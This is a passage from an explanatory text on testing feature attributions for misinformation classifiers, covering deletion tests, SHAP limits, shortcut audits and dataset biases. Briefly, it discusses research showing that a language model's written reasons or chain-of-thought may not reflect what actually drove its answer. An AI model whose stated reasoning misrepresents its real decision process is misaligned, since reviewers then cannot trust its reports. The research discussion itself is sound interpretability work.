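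Siwek and colleagues ranked words by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign, which can penalise a correct explanation. If the word with the largest attribution lowers the score, deleting it first will raise the score, as the explanation predicts, but the test will count the rise as a failure. Ranking words by their signed attributions avoids this problem.

### Why a deletion test can mislead

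Suppose an explanation of the lemon-water post ranks "stunned", "reverses", "diabetes" and "share" highest. Deleting them leaves "Doctors lemon water before they delete this". Nothing in the training data looks like that, so if the score falls, the four words may have mattered, or the classifier may give low scores to garbled text.

Deleting words to test an explanation can make it look better or worse than it is. For example, a classifier might have learned to recognise the smooth prose of a news agency and treat everything else as fake. Deleting almost any words from a true article will then make it look less like agency prose, so even a random explanation will seem to have found important words. Deleting words from a fake article may change nothing, so even a correct explanation will seem to have failed. Siwek and colleagues, who replaced words with blanks, suspect that this distorts the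 results for the sequential network most, because it accumulates context as it processes the text. They recommend using the results only to compare methods.

Such comparisons may still favour SHAP or LIME when these methods compute their attributions using the same kind of blanks as the comparison. A good result then shows that the explanation predicts how the classifier responds to texts with blanks. The classifier may respond differently to real posts, which have none.

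Deletion tests also work poorly when either of two words is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a classifier gives an empty post 0.10, adds 0.60 if the post contains "hoax", "cover-up" or both, and adds 0.10 for "shocking". A post with all three words scores 0.80. Deleting only "hoax" or only "cover-up" changes nothing because the other word is still there, but deleting "shocking" lowers the score to 0.70. Single deletions therefore suggest that only "shocking" matters. The SHAP values are 0.30 for "hoax", 0.30 for "cover-up" and 0.10 for "shocking". These values better explain the post's score. Deleting words one after another, without putting them back, would reveal the pair's effect, because the score drops by 0.60 once both are gone.

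A few precautions make the test more reliable. A developer can delete the same number of random words and check whether the score falls less. They can also repeat the test with fluent replacements, such as "Doctors said" for "Doctors stunned", and trust a result more if it appears both ways. Retraining the classifier on texts with gaps gets it used to them, but the test then describes the retrained classifier rather than the one that flagged the post. Using more than one measure also helps, since Kamp and colleagues point to a study in which comprehensiveness and other measures gave different results on whether explanations of a larger model were more faithful.

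### Other random seeds and other baselines

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. Rerunning the explanation method with a different seed shows whether it sampled enough masked posts to give stable top words.

Retraining with a different seed produces a new classifier. If its explanations differ from the old ones, both sets may be faithful, each to its own classifier. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared attributions across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between a tree-based model and a linear one. A platform that replaces its classifier with an equally accurate one therefore cannot assume that its old explanations still apply, even if the new one flags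 the same posts.

Kamp and colleagues used training seeds to look for patterns that come from the explanation method or the model instead of the meaning of the text. They built artificial texts of 20 tokens each, for example random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They then trained ten versions each of the language models BERT and the newer ModernBERT, which performed at chance because the labels were random. For each classifier, they recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest.

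If the methods were unbiased, the top token would have been equally likely to appear anywhere. Instead, on ModernBERT, a simple gradient method ranked tokens at the start of the text highest far more often than others, while integrated gradients spread the top tokens more evenly but ranked full stops above commas. These biases varied with the seed by more than chance would explain. A classifier with real signals to use may be less prone to them than one trained on noise, although some also appeared when Kamp and colleagues used real sentences. If explanations of a misinformation classifier keep highlighting the opening words of posts, a useful check is to shuffle the sentences and see whether the explanations still highlight the opening words.

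Changing the baseline is a different case because attributions are supposed to change with it. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) interpret an attribution as explaining how a score differs from the scores of chosen reference inputs. A word such as "diabetes" may therefore rank high when a post is compared with posts in general and low when it is compared with other health posts, and both rankings can be correct. Before telling the Page's owner that the headline's wording raised the score, a platform should check that this holds in both comparisons.

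### When methods disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to differences between the methods, such as which reference they use and how they remove a feature. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct.

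The "hoax" and "cover-up" example supports them. SHAP ranks "shocking" last and single deletions rank it first, but neither ranking is wrong, because SHAP divides the whole rise from the baseline among the words, while a single deletion measures the effect of one edit. However, if two methods estimate the same quantity, with the same reference and the same way of removing words, and still give different answers, at least one estimate is poor. A developer should therefore make these settings the same before comparing KernelSHAP with another estimator of SHAP values.

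Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods can agree when they share a property. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressors, which are features that have no statistical association with the label but help a model correct other features. There is still reason to be suspicious of an outlier, since the method that differed most from the others in Kamp and colleagues' experiments was also the most biased.

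Suppose false articles contain more exclamation marks than true ones of the same length, and longer articles of both kinds contain more than shorter ones. A classifier can then be more accurate if it counts exclamation marks and subtracts an amount that increases with length, even if true and false articles are equally long on average. All three methods will correctly give length an attribution, because the classifier uses it, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that long articles are more likely to be true.

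### A classifier whose workings are known

The most direct check is to explain a classifier simple enough to inspect. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, did this with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Its weights can be read directly, so the researchers could compare them with SHAP's explanation of the same model.

Bašić and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 training and 3,000 validation articles from NELA-GT-2019, a collection of news from 260 publishers that labels each article with its publisher's reliability rating. The features were up to 30,000 words and short phrases. The model was less accurate on publishers it had not seen, which confirms that it had partly learned to recognise publishers. The researchers computed SHAP values for every article, averaged the absolute values for each feature, and compared the resulting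 ranking of features with the ranking by weight.

The rankings by weight and by SHAP overlapped most in their top 17 features, where they shared ten (59 percent). Their top 50s shared 18. Eight names or web addresses of news outlets in the top 50 by weight were missing from SHAP's top 50, including "ap" (7th by weight), "natural news" (9th), "breitbart" (30th) and "cnn" (43rd). The Russian agency "tass" was the only outlet in both top 50s, ranking 3rd by weight and 30th by SHAP. SHAP's top 50 instead included many words with little meaning of their own, such as "the", which ranked only 6,557th by weight.

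Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP fails to detect the model's bias towards publishers and might not be suitable for text. Missing such a bias would be a serious fault, since finding biases like this is one of the main uses of attributions. But the two rankings measure different things, which alone could produce a result like this one.

As in the earlier calculation for "cure", a feature's SHAP value in a linear model with independent features is $w(x - \bar{x})$, its weight times its distance from the average. Consider a rare word with a large weight and a common word with a small one, where a feature is 1 if the word is in the text and 0 if not:

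| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that contain it | 1% | 50% |
| Weight | 4 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value in a text that contains it | 4 × 0.99 = 3.96 | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| SHAP value in a text without it | 4 × (−0.01) = −0.04 | 0.5 × (−0.50) = −0.25 |
| Average size over all texts | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The rare word has eight times the weight of the common one, but its average is less than a third as large because it contributes almost nothing in 99 texts out of 100. In a text that contains it, its SHAP value is about 16 times that of the common word. The rare word therefore ranks below the common word in dataset averages but above it in the explanation of any article that contains the rare word.

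A publisher's name is probably much like the rare word, and "the" is an extreme case of the common one. This likely explains the missing names, but Bašić and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and it cannot be confirmed from their paper. They do not state which version of SHAP or which reference texts they used. Their features were also TF-IDF values rather than 1s and 0s. A TF-IDF value rises with the number of times a word occurs in an article and falls with the number of articles that contain it. This shrinks the values of common words and so should weaken the effect. The explanation could be tested by multiplying each weight by the feature's average distance from its mean. If this reproduced SHAP's ranking, the averaging would be the cause and the individual explanations would be sound.

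The formula also allows the same word to be the top contributor towards "unreliable" in one article and towards "reliable" in another, even though the model's weights are fixed. Bašić and colleagues noticed such cases and, in a second complaint, called them impossible. They can occur because SHAP also gives an attribution to the absence of a word, with the opposite sign. With TF-IDF values, the sign can even change between two articles that both contain the word, if one uses it more than average and the other less.

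The study is still a good reason not to rely only on a plot of dataset averages when looking for publisher bias. A developer can also average each word's SHAP values over only the articles that contain it, which gives 3.96 for the rare word and 0.25 for the common one. Very rare words will then fill the top of the list, so it makes sense to include only words that appear in some minimum number of articles.

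Bašić and colleagues also looked at several dozen SHAP explanations of DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained on the same kind of data. In the explanation for an article on figure skating, "skating" pushed the prediction towards "unreliable" in the headline and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. They thought it unlikely that the model treated the word so differently in two similar contexts. But a language model processes each occurrence of a word in its context and position, so it might do exactly that. Replacing each occurrence separately and rescoring the article would be a better test than judging plausibility.

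### What the impossibility theorems prove

Checks like these can catch a bad explanation, but even a perfectly computed one cannot answer some questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this for questions about how the score changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. Their results apply to every method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the score's difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

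Suppose a model uses only the number of shares. It gives a post with 400 shares a score of 0.60, and its average score for the reference posts is 0.40, so the SHAP value is +0.20. Another model could give the same scores but respond differently if the post got ten more shares, with one model raising the score and the other lowering it. Someone who knows only the SHAP value can't tell which would happen.

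The central theorem generalises this. Imagine a user who has to decide between two descriptions of a model's behaviour near a post, such as "more shares raise the score" and "more shares lower it". Sensitivity is the user's guaranteed chance of recognising the second when it is true, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the first. For any rule that uses only the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

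A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. A rule guaranteed to recognise 90 percent of one kind can be guaranteed to recognise at most 10 percent of the other. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the post and any chosen attribution by changing the model's scores far from the post.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

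- The feature can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few. Counts of shares or readability scores qualify, but a word that is either present or absent does not clearly do so.
- Some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition and linear models do not, so the theorem cannot explain the results for Bašić and colleagues' logistic regression.

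The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it does not rule out that attributions are usually informative about the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the curves. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text, and tested whether attributions could reveal which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

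The theorem does not clearly cover words treated as present or absent, but a similar failure is easy to construct for them. Suppose a classifier scores an empty post 0.30, "WHO" alone 0.50, "cure" alone 0.60 and both together 0.40. Adding "WHO" to the empty post raises the score by 0.20, and adding it to "cure" lowers the score by 0.20. SHAP averages these two changes, so the value for "WHO" in the full post is exactly 0. Yet deleting "WHO" would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.60, enough to get the post flagged at a threshold of 0.50.

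Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. This can take many runs for continuous features, roughly 20,000 in one of their examples with ten features and a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Checking a single word in a flagged post may take only one. If the post's author wants to know whether it would still be flagged without "stunned", the platform can remove the word and score the post again.

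### How defenders of SHAP can answer

One defence of SHAP relies on Merrick and Taly's interpretation, which predates the theorems. They read a SHAP value as explaining why a post scored differently from the reference posts. On that reading, +0.20 for the number of shares is correct, even though it doesn't measure the effect of ten more shares. This defence is mathematically sound but less convincing as a defence of how people use SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the results. A post's author who sees "stunned" at the top of a list will probably also assume that removing the word would help.

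Another group of critics has published classifiers for which SHAP gives 0 to a feature that matters, with recent examples in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). Some have objected that SHAP and these critics' notion of relevance are just different measures of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and rejects it, arguing that SHAP's numbers would mislead people whatever meaning they were given. That goes too far, because the numbers need not mislead a user who understands them as a contrast with reference posts. Others found the examples artificial. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond that there are arbitrarily many such examples among classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. This shows that the problem extends beyond a few unusual cases,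 but not how often it affects a classifier trained on real posts.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could behave on other inputs, beyond those that the score itself rules out. The paper proves that SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, but becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Users can therefore learn more or less from the same SHAP values, depending on what else they know about the model.

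In a later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should supply this missing knowledge. They prove that SHAP values are informative when accompanied by a guarantee that the values vary little enough among similar inputs. In their example of a model that predicts heart disease, a card for a 43-year-old patient shows the SHAP values for age of the 50 most similar patients and limits on how far the prediction moves when only age changes. In one case, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls, because the effect of age depends on other features. The card shows very wide limits there, a sign to the doctor that the SHAP values should not be read as a trend.

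If a model only adds up separate effects of its features, there is no such discrepancy, and the SHAP values show exactly how the prediction changes with each feature, but few text classifiers are that simple. The cards are also designed for tabular data. A platform could make them more easily for a Page's record and the number of shares than for words, because with words it would first have to decide which posts count as similar.

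### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can also write out a reason for its verdict, such as "the post cites no medical source". Sun (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that people find such explanations easier to understand than highlighted words, but that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the process behind the model's decision. The only way to find out whether a plausible reason is also faithful is again to change the input and look at the verdict.

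For the lemon-water post, a developer could add a link to a medical journal. If the model's verdict and confidence stay the same, the missing source probably did not cause the verdict. The developer could also change something the written reason leaves out, such as the name of the Page. If the verdict changes, the written reason omitted a cause. The first test has the same weakness as deleting "hoax" while "cover-up" remains. If two reasons were each enough for the verdict and the explanation included only one, removing that one would change nothing.

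Some models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning, but the answer may not depend on those steps. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether it does, and part of Sun's thesis is a framework for testing how reliable those measures are. A low score could mean that the answer does not depend on the reasoning or that the measure is poor.

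Sun's thesis also includes a method that uses highlighted words to guide a model as it writes its explanation. This ties the explanation to highlights that a deletion test can check. However, mistakes in the highlights can carry over into fluent prose, where a reader is less likely to notice them, so a developer should test the highlights first.

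## Using attributions to find what a classifier has wrongly learned

A classifier that treats a plea to share as a sign of falsity has learned a shortcut, since true posts can contain such pleas too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) cites research showing a similar fault in classifiers that judge whether a film review is favourable. When a review includes a rating such as "3 out of 10", they largely ignore the rest of the text. Because they are usually right, their accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, but attributions that consistently rank the rating as the most important feature do. Developers can check misinformation classifiers for shortcuts in the same way.

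### The audit in six steps

1. Collect attributions for many posts, including some that the classifier got wrong. Average each feature's values over the posts that contain it as well as over all posts, because the second average can hide a rare feature such as a publisher's name.
2. List the high-ranking features that have no bearing on truth. In the lemon-water post, "Share before they delete this" would be a candidate.
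3. Turn each one into a hypothesis that could prove wrong, such as "a plea to share raises the score whatever the post claims".
4. Change the inputs. Add the plea to true posts, remove it from false ones and score them again. If the scores barely move, drop the hypothesis.
5. Change the training data and retrain. The developer can delete the feature, replace it with something neutral, or add examples that break the pattern, such as true posts with pleas to share.
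6. Test the old and new classifiers on data from elsewhere. The original test set usually contains the same shortcut as the training data, so a better classifier may score lower on it.

The fourth step is necessary because attributions can raise false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data so that they knew which models relied on them, and found that feature attributions sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use one.

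### A COVID-19 classifier that relied on link markers and place names

González Silot, Montoro-Montarroso and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, carried out most of these steps on a classifier of COVID-19 posts. They trained it on Constraint, a dataset of 10,700 English posts, about half of them false. Before training, they replaced every link with the marker `$URL$`. SHAP showed that in some posts the classifier relied heavily on this marker. The true posts in Constraint came from Twitter, while the false ones also came from Facebook, WhatsApp and fact-checking sites, so a link may have helped reveal where a post came from.

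The researchers removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user names, retrained the classifier and ran SHAP again. This time the influential words included "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Nicaragua" and "Netflix". Names like these are rare in the dataset and sometimes appear mostly under one label, so the classifier can learn that a country's name means "false". The researchers therefore used a second model to replace each name with its category: person, organisation, location or miscellaneous. "Bolivia approved the use of chlorine dioxide" became, in effect, "[location] approved the use of chlorine dioxide". A person would need the country's name to fact-check that sentence, but all the classifier had learned about Bolivia was how often its name appeared under each label.

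To measure the effect, they used the F1 score, which combines precision (here, how often the classifier is right when it gives a label) with recall (the share of posts with that label that it finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 of 0.45. The scores below average the F1 for "true" and the F1 for "false", on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a classifier on each of three COVID-19 datasets in turn and tested it on all three:

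| Trained on | Tested on | F1 before | F1 after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 98.50 | 96.95 | −1.55 |
| Constraint | CTF | 31.49 | 54.00 | +22.51 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.04 | 58.98 | +3.94 |
| CTF | CTF | 96.50 | 96.50 | 0.00 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.10 | 66.31 | +40.21 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 30.95 | 41.89 | +10.94 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.14 | 90.29 | −8.85 |
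| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.16 | 52.93 | −1.23 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.37 | 66.71 | +41.34 |

Five of the six outside scores rose, and one fell slightly. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 65.78 percent on outside data, but it includes an arithmetic error. The rise from 30.95 to 41.89 is a gain of 35 percent, not the 1.29 percent the paper reports. Correcting this would raise the average to about 71 percent. Percentages are a poor measure here, though, because a small starting score makes any gain look large. The average gain was about 20 points.

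Four of the six original outside scores were no better than a classifier would get by giving every post the same label, which is between 29 and 37 depending on the dataset and the label. Labelling posts at random would score about 50. The two lowest scores, 26.10 and 25.37, were worse than either method would get, which means that what the classifier had learned tended to lead it to the wrong label. After the changes, two outside scores were around 66, three were between 52 and 59, and one was still below 50. The classifiers transferred better, but none of them would be fit to flag posts from a new source.

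The outside tests also cannot show whether cleaning the text or replacing names helped, because the researchers applied both changes together. When they trained on the COVID-19 Fake News dataset, cleaning had little to remove, since the dataset's creators had already taken out links, hashtags, emojis and user names. The score on Constraint still rose by 41 points. Replacing names may have caused this, or cleaning the Constraint posts may have made them look more like the training data. In the second case, the researchers would have fixed a mismatch between two datasets rather than a shortcut in the classifier.

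No comparison shows that SHAP was needed to choose the changes, either. Removing links and user names is routine, as the third dataset shows, and a developer might well have thought of masking names without SHAP. A fair test would have one team choose changes from SHAP values and another from simple word counts, then compare the teams' outside scores.

### Simpler checks that find the same faults

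Word counts and simple models can reveal much about what a classifier has wrongly learned. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression on headlines from FakeNewsNet, a dataset built from fact-checking sites, and examined the model's weights. The words most strongly associated with "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and a misspelt "jennifer". Fact-checkers had mostly chosen clickbait stories about celebrities, so the names predicted the label. The simple model reached about 78 percent accuracy, and a neural network given the articles as well as the headlines reached only 81 percent. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating such a small gap, together with unreasonable top words, as a warning about the dataset.

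In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) applied a similar check to dozens of datasets. They gave a model only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, after removing words such as "the", and measured how well it predicted the labels. It did so well on 12 datasets that they advise caution about training on them. One was TruthSeeker2023, where nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, although the labels vary more for tweets that mention Trump. Tweets with the word "pfizer" are consistently labelled false, and those with "marijuana" are always labelled true. In a second check, they gave the model only the date of each item, or the part of a tweet's identification number that reflects its date. ISOT, the dataset whose "real" articles all come from Reuters, failed both checks.

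These checks take little computing and need no explanation method, so it makes sense to run them first. But they describe only the dataset, and a classifier may not use every shortcut in its training data. Attributions can show which shortcuts appear to matter to the classifier a platform runs, and which posts they affect.

### Testing on publishers the classifier has never seen

To test whether a classifier has merely learned to recognise publishers, developers split the data by publisher, so that no publisher has articles in both the training and the test set. In the more usual random split, the classifier has already seen other articles from the publishers it meets in the test. Bašić and colleagues tried both splits on NELA-GT-2019, and Zhou and colleagues had done the same on the previous year's edition:

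| Classifier | Study | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, unseen publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Bašić and colleagues | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| DistilBERT | Bašić and colleagues | 91.3% | 75.4% |
| Logistic regression, headlines only | Zhou and colleagues | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, a larger language model | Zhou and colleagues | 96.9% | 80.4% |

Guessing would score 50 percent in every case. In the study by Bašić and colleagues, DistilBERT's lead over logistic regression shrank from 7.5 points with the random split to less than one with unseen publishers, so most of its advantage came from familiar publishers. DistilBERT also caught fewer of the articles labelled unreliable, falling from 91 percent to 65 percent.

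Zhou and colleagues also tested more directly whether a model can memorise publishers. They randomly shuffled the labels among the publishers, so that "unreliable" no longer reflected reliability, and retrained the models. RoBERTa still reached 95.0 percent on new articles from the same publishers. It could only have done this by learning which label went with which publisher.

Shortcuts don't account for all of the drop on unseen publishers, because new publishers may also cover different subjects. The result also depends heavily on which publishers the developer holds back. Over five splits, RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from below 60 percent to over 90 percent, and was highest on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. A single split, such as the one Bašić and colleagues used, therefore gives a rough estimate.

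More varied training data appears to help classifiers handle new publishers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, used 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers and masked text that identified the publisher. Their classifiers' Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification, fell from 0.48 on familiar publishers to 0.37 on new ones. When they trained on only the largest publisher of each type, the average gap between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5. A dataset like ISOT, whose real articles all come from one publisher, is close to this case.

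Besides unseen publishers, a classifier can be tested on events or political leanings missing from its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found no drop in performance on COVID-19 articles when they left the pandemic out of the training data. But when they left out right-leaning publishers, the classifier's score on those publishers fell from 0.56 to 0.19. A platform that tested only on new events would have missed this drop, and might have made far more mistakes with one side's news than with the other's.

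### A credibility feature that was really a publisher's name

Replacing words with more meaningful features does not by itself solve the problem. In *Fake News Theories*, Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026) built a classifier from features that theories of persuasion and credibility suggest, such as vague language, negative emotion, supporting evidence and source credibility. Source credibility ranked first wherever the data identified publishers. It accounted for 45.8 percent of total importance on ReCOVery, a dataset of COVID-19 news, and 97.2 percent on GossipCop, which covers celebrity news. SHAP also ranked it first on ReCOVery.

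The publisher feature does not measure credibility, so its ranking is not direct evidence for the theory that credible sources publish credible news. Cao and colleagues gave each publisher its own column, with a 1 for that publisher's articles and a 0 for all others, and the classifier learned from the labels what each column predicted. A new publisher would have no column. Cao and colleagues caution that publishers may be strongly associated with labels in some datasets, and that the ranking does not prove that source credibility matters most. A credibility rating from an independent organisation would be a better feature, because it could also cover publishers missing from the training data.

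The second step of an audit should therefore look at how a feature is calculated as well as its name. Another feature in the same study, "information complexity", is a reading-ease score. Higher scores mean easier text, but the paper treats them as meaning more complex text, so anyone relying on the label would read the SHAP plot backwards.

The other features did not rank consistently either, with a rank correlation of only 0.167 between their importance in ReCOVery and in a second general dataset. A feature may rank high in one dataset because of how the dataset's creators collected the articles, so the ranking alone does not show what distinguishes false news in general.

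### Checking the score before reading the explanation

*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on English articles about the war in Ukraine, 3,219 from propaganda sites and 1,004 from mainstream outlets. One classifier used only a numerical summary of the words. A hybrid also used the article's genre, its topic and counts of persuasion techniques, such as loaded language. The researchers split the data four ways: at random, by source, by the mainstream outlets' political leaning, and by those outlets' credibility.

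The text-only classifier had an accuracy of 79.45 percent with the random and political splits, but only 20.54 percent with the other two. These scores match those of a model that gives every article the same label. If 79.45 percent of the test articles are propaganda, labeling them all "propaganda" gives 79.45 percent accuracy, and labeling them all "reliable" gives about 20.5 percent. The F1 scores for propaganda, 88.54 and 0, also match. The drop in accuracy therefore cannot show that the classifier learned a shortcut that failed on new sources.

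Faye and colleagues conclude that the added features made the hybrid more robust. However, its accuracy was 78.08 percent with the random split, 69.86 percent with the political split and 79.45 percent with the other two, never higher than that of always answering "propaganda". Using SHAP, they found that the text contributed most with the random split, while persuasion techniques contributed comparatively more with the credibility split. These values may accurately describe what moved the hybrid's scores, but they cannot show that the persuasion features helped it to recognise propaganda. Developers should compare a classifier with a constant answer, which takes a minute, before interpreting any attributions.

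### What an audit can miss

A list of the top ten words can miss a shortcut that is spread over many words. Suppose a classifier raises the score of gloomy articles, and 80 gloomy words in one article add 0.005 each. Together they add 0.40, but a single exclamation mark that adds 0.05 ranks above each of them, so the list would not show that tone matters most. Adding up the values of related words helps, but only if the developer already suspects tone.

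Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested for such shortcuts without attributions. For instance, they selected training examples in which false items were mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive, then reversed the pairing in the test set. As a control, they trained the same classifier on a random selection of the same size. On Pheme, a dataset of Twitter rumours, reversing the tone cut accuracy from 89.7 to 31.0 percent. Reversing how predictable the wording was cut it from 82.5 to 42.1 percent, and reversing topic or subjective style lowered it by about 15 points. On some other datasets, accuracy stayed the same or rose.

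The researchers had deliberately strengthened these patterns in the training data. In Pheme as a whole, true and false items have a similar mix of tones. The results therefore show how readily a classifier learns such a shortcut when the training data contain one, but they do not measure how much an ordinary classifier trained on Pheme relies on it. A developer can check an existing classifier by rewriting some articles in a different tone without changing their claims, then scoring them again.

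The second step depends on a person recognising that a feature is irrelevant. "Netflix" stands out in a list of signs of COVID-19 misinformation, but "2018" might not. Zhou and colleagues found that "2018" was one of the strongest signs of reliable news in FakeNewsNet, but of unreliable content in a collection of Reddit posts. It probably reflects when the researchers gathered each type of content, but someone auditing only one of the datasets could easily overlook it.

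Adebayo and colleagues found that the explanation methods they tested were ineffective when users did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background in an image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. This line of research compares explanations of models that rely on a shortcut with explanations of models that do not. Someone auditing a platform's only classifier has no version known to be free of shortcuts for comparison, but they can plant an artificial shortcut, such as a particular word, in a copy of the training data, retrain, and check whether their explanation method finds it. If the method misses the planted word, its failure to find shortcuts in the real classifier is weak evidence that there are none.

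**Errors in the labels.** Auditors usually assume the labels are correct. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an accurate Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report is labeled "unreliable" because of the newspaper's rating. If a classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct in the test, and the attributions may point to ordinary words. Testing on publishers left out of the training data does not help, because their labels have the same weakness.

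Verhoeven and colleagues checked by hand 157 articles from across their publisher categories and judged only 30 likely or almost certain to lack credibility. Of these, 26 came from publishers rated as questionable or as promoting conspiracies or pseudoscience, so the ratings are informative. But many of the other articles from such publishers must have looked acceptable when read on their own. The only way to find such labelling errors is to have people read a sample of articles without seeing the labels, then compare their judgements with the labels.

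## Why an attribution does not show that the content is false

Suppose a developer has removed every known shortcut from a classifier and confirmed that its attributions are faithful. The attributions for the lemon-water post are then an accurate account of its score. They still do not show that the post is false, because the following argument has a gap before its last step:

1. A feature attribution shows how much each feature raised or lowered the score.
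2. The score reflects how closely the post resembles examples labelled false.
3. The attribution therefore shows which features make the post resemble those examples.
4. The post is therefore false.

A post that resembles posts labeled false would certainly be false if the labels were correct and posts with the same features always had the same truth value. If posts with the same features can differ in truth, resemblance can only make falsity more or less likely. How likely depends on whether the labels record falsity, whether the patterns in the training data also hold for the posts being scored, and whether false posts are common enough that most flagged posts are false.

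The premise about labels is weakest when a dataset gives every article its publisher's rating, but it can also fail when fact-checkers have examined each claim. *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto) cites a 2018 comparison by Lim, which found that two major fact-checking organisations seldom agreed on how accurate a claim was. The paper therefore counts a predicted verdict as correct even if it is one step away from the label on the scale, such as "true" for a claim labelled "mostly true". A classifier trained on one organisation's verdicts partly learns how that organisation separates one rating from the next.

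### Two posts with the same explanation

Posts with the same features can differ in truth. For example, "WHO confirms miracle cure" is false, while "WHO: no miracle cure exists" is true. Both contain "miracle", "cure" and "WHO", so the three-word classifier gives each a score of 0.80, with SHAP values of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.10 for those words. Any threshold therefore flags both posts or neither. A different explanation method could not distinguish the posts either, because it would receive the same classifier and the same features for both.

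A larger model that also uses the words "confirms" and "no" could give the two posts different scores. But similar pairs exist for any classifier whose only input is text. Suppose a hoaxer posts "The health minister resigned this morning" on Monday, and a reporter posts the same sentence on Tuesday, when the minister has resigned. Only the second post is true. Adding the date as a feature would distinguish the posts, but the classifier would still need information about what the minister did.

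True and false statements that differ by one word are nearly as hard to tell apart. In *MedFabric* (2026), a single edit makes a true medical statement false. The edit changes a number, swaps one immune-system protein for another, or changes "higher" to "lower" or "with" to "without". Both versions are fluent and in the same style, so a reader needs the source passage to tell which is true.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already measured this problem in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They made New York Times articles false by adding and removing words such as "not", then trained a detector on examples of the altered articles. With one negation added and one removed, the detector was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With six or ten changes, it reached 65 percent. In another test, a language model added answers to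 questions about CNN articles, and a detector distinguished true answers from false ones with 71 percent accuracy. Detectors of the same kind were very good at identifying machine-written sentences. Schuster and colleagues conclude that style can identify who or what wrote a text, but that a language model writes true and false sentences in much the same style.

Their detector is old, and a current language model would probably catch more of the altered articles because its training data covered the events. But it would be checking the articles against outside information, which is a different method from judging their style.

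### How likely a flagged post is to be false

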